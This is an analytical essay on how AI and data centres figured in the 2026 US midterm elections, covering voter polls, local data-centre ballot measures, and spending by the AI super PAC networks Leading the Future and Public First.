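Economic worries dominated before the campaign began. In an April Pew survey of 5,103 adults, economic issues ranked highest among the country's problems, and alarm about health costs and the budget deficit had grown over the year (Shepard 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*). By early October, 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

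EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. When asked about the most important issues in their vote, 35% of respondents named AI, well behind the economy (85%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

Gallup asked registered voters that month to rate the importance of 11 issues. Half called the economy and healthcare extremely important (Targeted News Service), compared with 47% for Iran and 30% for data-centre construction (EconoTimes). Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), so some of that 30% may reflect how engaged Democrats were in general.

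AI barely shows up in poll results when people have to name a problem themselves. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership with 14%. AI did not get its own category, and only 2% of answers fitted no category. The pollsters may have counted answers about losing work to AI under the economy. Leicht expects concern about AI to appear in polls under other issues like this.

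Polls taken around election day seem to contradict each other. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its headline from exit polls in which a majority of voters called data centres a top issue. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek event a week after the vote that AI came last among the options his firm offered for what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

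| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres were a major factor in their vote | CBS News exit polls, Nov 2026 | Over half |
| AI was among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, Oct 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% |
| Data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote | Gallup, Oct 2026, in EconoTimes | 30% |
| AI was one of the two most important issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
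| AI was what drove their vote | Cygnal, Nov 2026, in Mills | 1% |

Most of the disagreement comes from how many issues respondents could choose, since a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, but not the most crucial issue. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the Associated Press's election-day survey said the most important issue was the economy and three in ten said it was the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues.

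Senior congressional staff had expected this. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters. 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. An aide who didn't expect AI to be a top issue for voters would have had little reason to raise frontier safety with a boss facing re-election.

### How most people can worry and few vote on it

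An issue changes votes only if voters care about it more than other issues and think one candidate would handle it better. AI met neither condition. In late September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job, according to Labow.

Among 1,000 voters who matched the polls, about 640 would think AI is developing too fast and 350 would count it among the important issues in their vote, but only ten would vote mainly because of it. If those ten split between the parties as the public does on which party it trusts more, the Democrats would gain less than one vote. These figures come from separate polls with different samples, so the calculation is only an illustration, but even with ten times as many such voters, the Democrats would gain fewer than five votes.

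Party loyalty also limits how much concern about AI affects votes. CBS News found that most Republicans did not want a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Opinions about a party can also affect opinions about AI. In Labow's poll, 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, about the same as his overall approval. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) put that overall figure at 30% a few days later. Many people who said he was handling AI badly probably thought he was handling everything badly.

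Data centres may have divided the parties more clearly than AI did. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in that finding, publicised the poll. Voters who had just chosen a Democrat might also have preferred Democrats on almost any other issue.

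An issue that decides few votes can still change what politicians feel free to do. Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can therefore vote for strict AI rules with little risk of angering voters, though few voters would punish them for doing nothing.

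### The data-centre ballot measures

Voters in dozens of towns and counties could act on data centres without choosing a party. Mills cites a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia in which the side that opposed development won 40 of 41 local contests. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) tracked 47 measures in ten states and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46. The two counts evidently used different definitions of a measure (Lundry counts four rezonings in one Ohio city as four), but each had only one exception.

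Most of the results were lopsided. The side favouring restrictions won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings, with about 80% in favour. Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, voted to lock in a ban. When Lundry wrote, 83% of the votes counted were in favour, and some ballots had not yet been counted.

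These places were not a random sample of the country. A measure usually gets on the ballot because someone local has organised to put it there. The measures also reached few voters, well under 1% of the more than 100 million who voted in each of the previous two midterms. However, CBS News also found big majorities against a local data centre nationally and in every Senate battleground, so a wider vote would probably have gone the same way by a smaller margin.

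Commentators disagree about what voters meant. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, reads the results as a revolt against tech oligarchs. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the visible part of that issue. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". If she is right, frontier safety will be hard to turn into a local vote, because a model has no local site for residents to object to.

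The restricting side lost only one measure, and it was the one closest to what safety advocates want. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Across the country, the restricting side averaged 76% on measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on those that did not, including Harwood's. A few hundred votes in one town prove nothing about audits of frontier models, but the pattern suggests that voters respond more to a named project than to a procedure for reviewing projects, and most of the safety advocates' demands are procedures.

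The votes are therefore very weak evidence of voters' views on frontier safety. Someone who wants lower electricity bills can vote against a data centre without any opinion on loss of control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek event that voters were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. He heard people say that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Safety advocates could appeal to that general unease, but so could a union or a candidate who wants to break up technology companies.

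Several articles, including Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), credit the data-centre backlash with helping Democrats win other races. Their best examples are Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where many data centres are being built. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in all three states. But Democrats also won Senate races in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and South Carolina, so a national swing could explain the three governorships about as well. An October survey of registered voters in five battleground states also found that data centres were not a major priority, according to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026).

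### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks supplied most of the AI-related money in congressional races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to counter it, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
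|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through an associated non-profit; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Competitive general-election races | Lost its biggest, in South Carolina | Spent $600,000 against a Republican in Colorado, who lost |
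| Republicans it had helped in primaries | Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who lost in November | Rhett Marques in Alabama, who lost in November; Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, who won |

These figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*; White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*; and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

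Published totals for AI spending range from about $10 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI groups together, whole campaign | White |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

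The two networks' primary spending and Leading the Future's general-election spending total about $61 million. The remaining roughly $18 million would cover Public First's general-election spending and spending by groups outside both networks. One of those outside groups, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republicans in four Senate races, all of which the Republicans lost.

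The largest spending total is a poor guide to AI money. In Ohio, cryptocurrency groups alone spent more than $64 million in a failed attempt to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The amount a group raises can also differ from what it spends on candidates. Leading the Future began with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, but it did not spend all of the difference on congressional races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), it sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the money harder to trace. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

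### New York's 12th district

The networks' most expensive race was for a congressional seat in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary usually wins the seat. Bores, a state assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran in the June primary. He was the closest thing safety advocates had to a candidate of their own, because he had already negotiated a frontier AI law.

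Leading the Future tried to defeat Bores, and Public First tried to elect him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The race accounted for two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending.

Spending estimates differ here too. Sledge found that the networks together spent $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. Leicht wrote in July that $19 million had gone to support Bores, which is more than Stan attributes to Public First and may include spending by other groups. By every estimate, his supporters spent well over what Leading the Future spent against him.

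Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but its attacks may have made no difference, because Leicht describes Lasher as the presumptive nominee from the start. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get an opponent of regulation elected. Bores's defeat may still discourage other politicians from sponsoring frontier AI bills if they forget that the winner campaigned on AI safety too.

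Bores's defeat deprived safety advocates of expertise more than of a vote. Lasher may well support the same bills, but few members of Congress could draft one. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny, and he later signed the September letter to Senate leaders. Leicht agrees that the fight raised Bores's profile and got people talking about technology money in elections, but thinks nobody has a convincing account of what happened. A single race can't show whether Public First's money lifted Bores from third place or paid for advertisements to people who had already decided on Lasher.

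### South Carolina and the general election

After New York, Leading the Future became much more careful. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future was spending mostly on safe seats. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

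South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. White published a day earlier, so late filings may account for some of the gap. White's figure includes spending on Graham's primary runoff, which helps explain why the total was so high when so little AI money went to contested general elections.

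Andrews evidently thought that voters would hold a link to data centres against Graham, which is interesting in a conservative state. But her nickname for him referred only to data centres, not to preemption or frontier safety. The result does not show whether the nickname won her votes, because Democrats were winning in many places where they had not won for years.

Most Republicans whom either network supported also lost, according to a Fortune tally of the closest races, cited by Stan. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". However, the tally includes Republicans backed by Public First as well as those backed by Leading the Future, so these candidates had their party in common but not their views on regulation.

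Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Kiley and colleagues found that a month earlier, Democrats led by eight points in preferences for the House and 44% of voters saw their vote as one against Trump. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. A Republican in a close race was therefore likely to lose regardless of what an AI super PAC did.

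### Why win rates mislead

Super PACs can produce almost any success rate by choosing their races. A network that gives small sums to 18 candidates who are certain to win and large sums to two who lose can truthfully report that 90% of its candidates won. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and thinks it both improves a super PAC's record and buys or rewards loyalty.

White's *Election results* examined the primaries for 88 seats in which cryptocurrency and AI groups spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, which suggests that they did worse in the contests where they spent most. In the general election, the side they supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

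Neither record measures how the money affected the results. A better test would compare Republicans who had a network's support with similar Republicans who did not, in districts with the same partisan balance. Even this test would be imperfect, because the networks may have picked candidates for reasons related to their chances of winning, such as a private poll showing that a candidate was at risk of losing.

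In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. A second super PAC focused mainly on AI regulation had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. But Rutinel was a Democrat challenging a Republican in a competitive seat, so the national swing favored him regardless of this spending. Anyone who excuses Public First's defeats because of the swing has to discount this victory for the same reason.

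### Did the money buy access or silence?

It is too early to know whether the money bought access. Most of the winners take their seats in January 2027, and donors will learn what their spending achieved when Congress next votes on preemption. A group that wants access has good reason to spend on safe seats, because the candidates it supports are sure to be in office. This might be why Leading the Future spent so much on races it could not influence.

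Leicht thinks the money has instead made politicians avoid the subject. AI money tends to make a race about AI, which candidates who want to talk about other things would rather avoid. He wrote in July that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position and that some candidates refused to engage with AI policy at all. On this account, both networks are to blame, because a donation from Public First invites an attack from Leading the Future.

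It is hard to tell why a candidate never mentions frontier safety. The candidate may fear a super PAC, or may have seen that voters rank the issue last. Even in April, two months before Bores lost, hardly any of the congressional staff surveyed thought AI would matter to voters.

Some evidence also counts against Leicht. Democrats in several states campaigned loudly against data centres, and in September senators from both parties started to draft a bill on catastrophic risk. But data centres were so unpopular that candidates could safely attack them, and two of the senators involved, Ted Cruz and John Thune, were not up for election. The money seems to have had the least influence where voters already had strong opinions. If it deterred anyone, it was probably candidates who might have raised the less familiar parts of AI policy, which safety advocates care about most.

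Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that punished hostile candidates in 2024. White points out that much of Fairshake's power depends on fear, and that legislators have less reason to be afraid after Brown won in Ohio. South Carolina probably had a similar but smaller effect on Leading the Future's reputation. Safety advocates can therefore tell a nervous legislator that the industry's money did not decide the general election, though the advocates' own money did not decide it either.

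### One safety network or many?

Leicht expects much more money to arrive, because employees of frontier companies will become very rich as their companies go public, and many of them think the government has handled AI badly. He argued in July that they would find only a few organisations able to spend their money well, all connected to each other and committed to similar tactics. He proposes "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", meaning many separate groups set up before the money arrives.

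His main reason is that a small cluster of groups is an easy target. If a few organisations with similar donors represent AI safety, opponents can raise money against them and run advertisements about them. Opponents also don't need to match their spending, since discrediting a campaign costs less than running one. And when a single network represents each side, a win for one embarrasses the other, so both end up spending heavily in the same districts. He gives New York's 12th district as an example.

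He also thinks different politicians need different messengers. A right-wing candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about extinction but would refuse to meet a group with ties to an AI company. Getting sixty votes in the Senate requires support from both parties, so advocates need people who can make the case to each.

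Leicht takes the case for concentration seriously. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and say no Democrat can win a majority while fighting labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion at once. They conclude that safety donors should put everything behind one strategy that these allies can accept. Political operatives also told Leicht that leaving Bores undefended would have given Leading the Future a reputation for ending careers. A dozen small groups would have struggled to put $15 million into one primary.

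The midterms strengthened this argument in one respect, because Democrats will control both chambers in January. But they do not have the presidency, and most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate. A safety movement that only Democrats trust could get a bill through the House but not the Senate.

Leicht replies that extra money does little in a fiercely contested race. He thinks donors should first persuade many politicians to care about frontier safety, which is fairly cheap, before trying to get particular ones elected. The Bores campaign fits his view, although it is only one race. The general election also fits, because neither network's money visibly outweighed the national mood.

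Leicht says less about the costs of dispersal. The more safety groups there are, the more easily a legislator who wants political cover for a weak bill can find one to endorse it. A promise from one group would also be less useful to allies such as unions, because it would not bind the others. Leicht accepts that the groups would disagree openly and welcomes this, because he thinks safety advocates have not yet settled on the best policy. His plan works only if the new groups have different donors and aims, and he warns that credible staff and reputations take time to build.

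### What Anthropic's money gains and costs

Anthropic is the largest known source of money on the safety side, having given $40 million to the non-profit linked to Public First. The company stipulated that this money could not be used on elections, according to Sledge. It can still help indirectly by covering the network's other costs, which leaves more of the remaining donations to spend on candidates. Public First outspent Leading the Future in New York. Without support on this scale, safety advocates would have had only a small fraction of Leading the Future's funds.

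The money also signals to politicians that an AI company can operate under stricter rules, which makes it harder for the rest of the industry to call those rules unworkable. This helps safety advocates most when they talk to moderates who fear harming American companies.

The restriction on Anthropic's gifts does least to reassure the allies. Many of them joined the coalition because they distrust AI companies, and they have no strong reason to make an exception for one. Public Citizen, which signed the September letter, has published an analysis of what it calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs, which are modeled on Fairshake. Sledge treats the two AI networks as parts of one industry lobby, under a headline about AI trying to buy the midterms. White describes Public First's side as a "faction of AI money". Few people who read that an AI company gave millions will learn which account the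 money went into.

Allies can also ask what Public First would do if Anthropic, its donor, opposed one of their demands. The question has seldom come up so far, because Anthropic and safety groups both supported the Illinois audits. It would come up if safety groups sought a pause in frontier training or heavy liability for developers. If Public First stayed quiet about such a proposal, its allies could not tell whether it objected on the merits or was protecting a donor.

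The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC funded by teachers' unions, is another source of campaign money. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win her Republican primary. The alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and the Democrat, Don Davis, kept his seat. The alliance does not have to defend ties to an AI company, so other allies can work with it more easily. But its money comes from union members, so it is likely to share their priorities.

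Anthropic's money has not yet broken up the coalition. At least twelve organisations from outside the safety field signed the September letter, three months after the New York primary, and two of them, Common Cause and Issue One, exist largely to reduce the influence of money in politics. Leading the Future's attack on Bores did not deter these organisations either, although Leicht had predicted in 2025 that hostile spending might isolate safety groups. However, signing a letter was a small commitment for these allies, and nobody asked them to accept Anthropic's money or to defend it.
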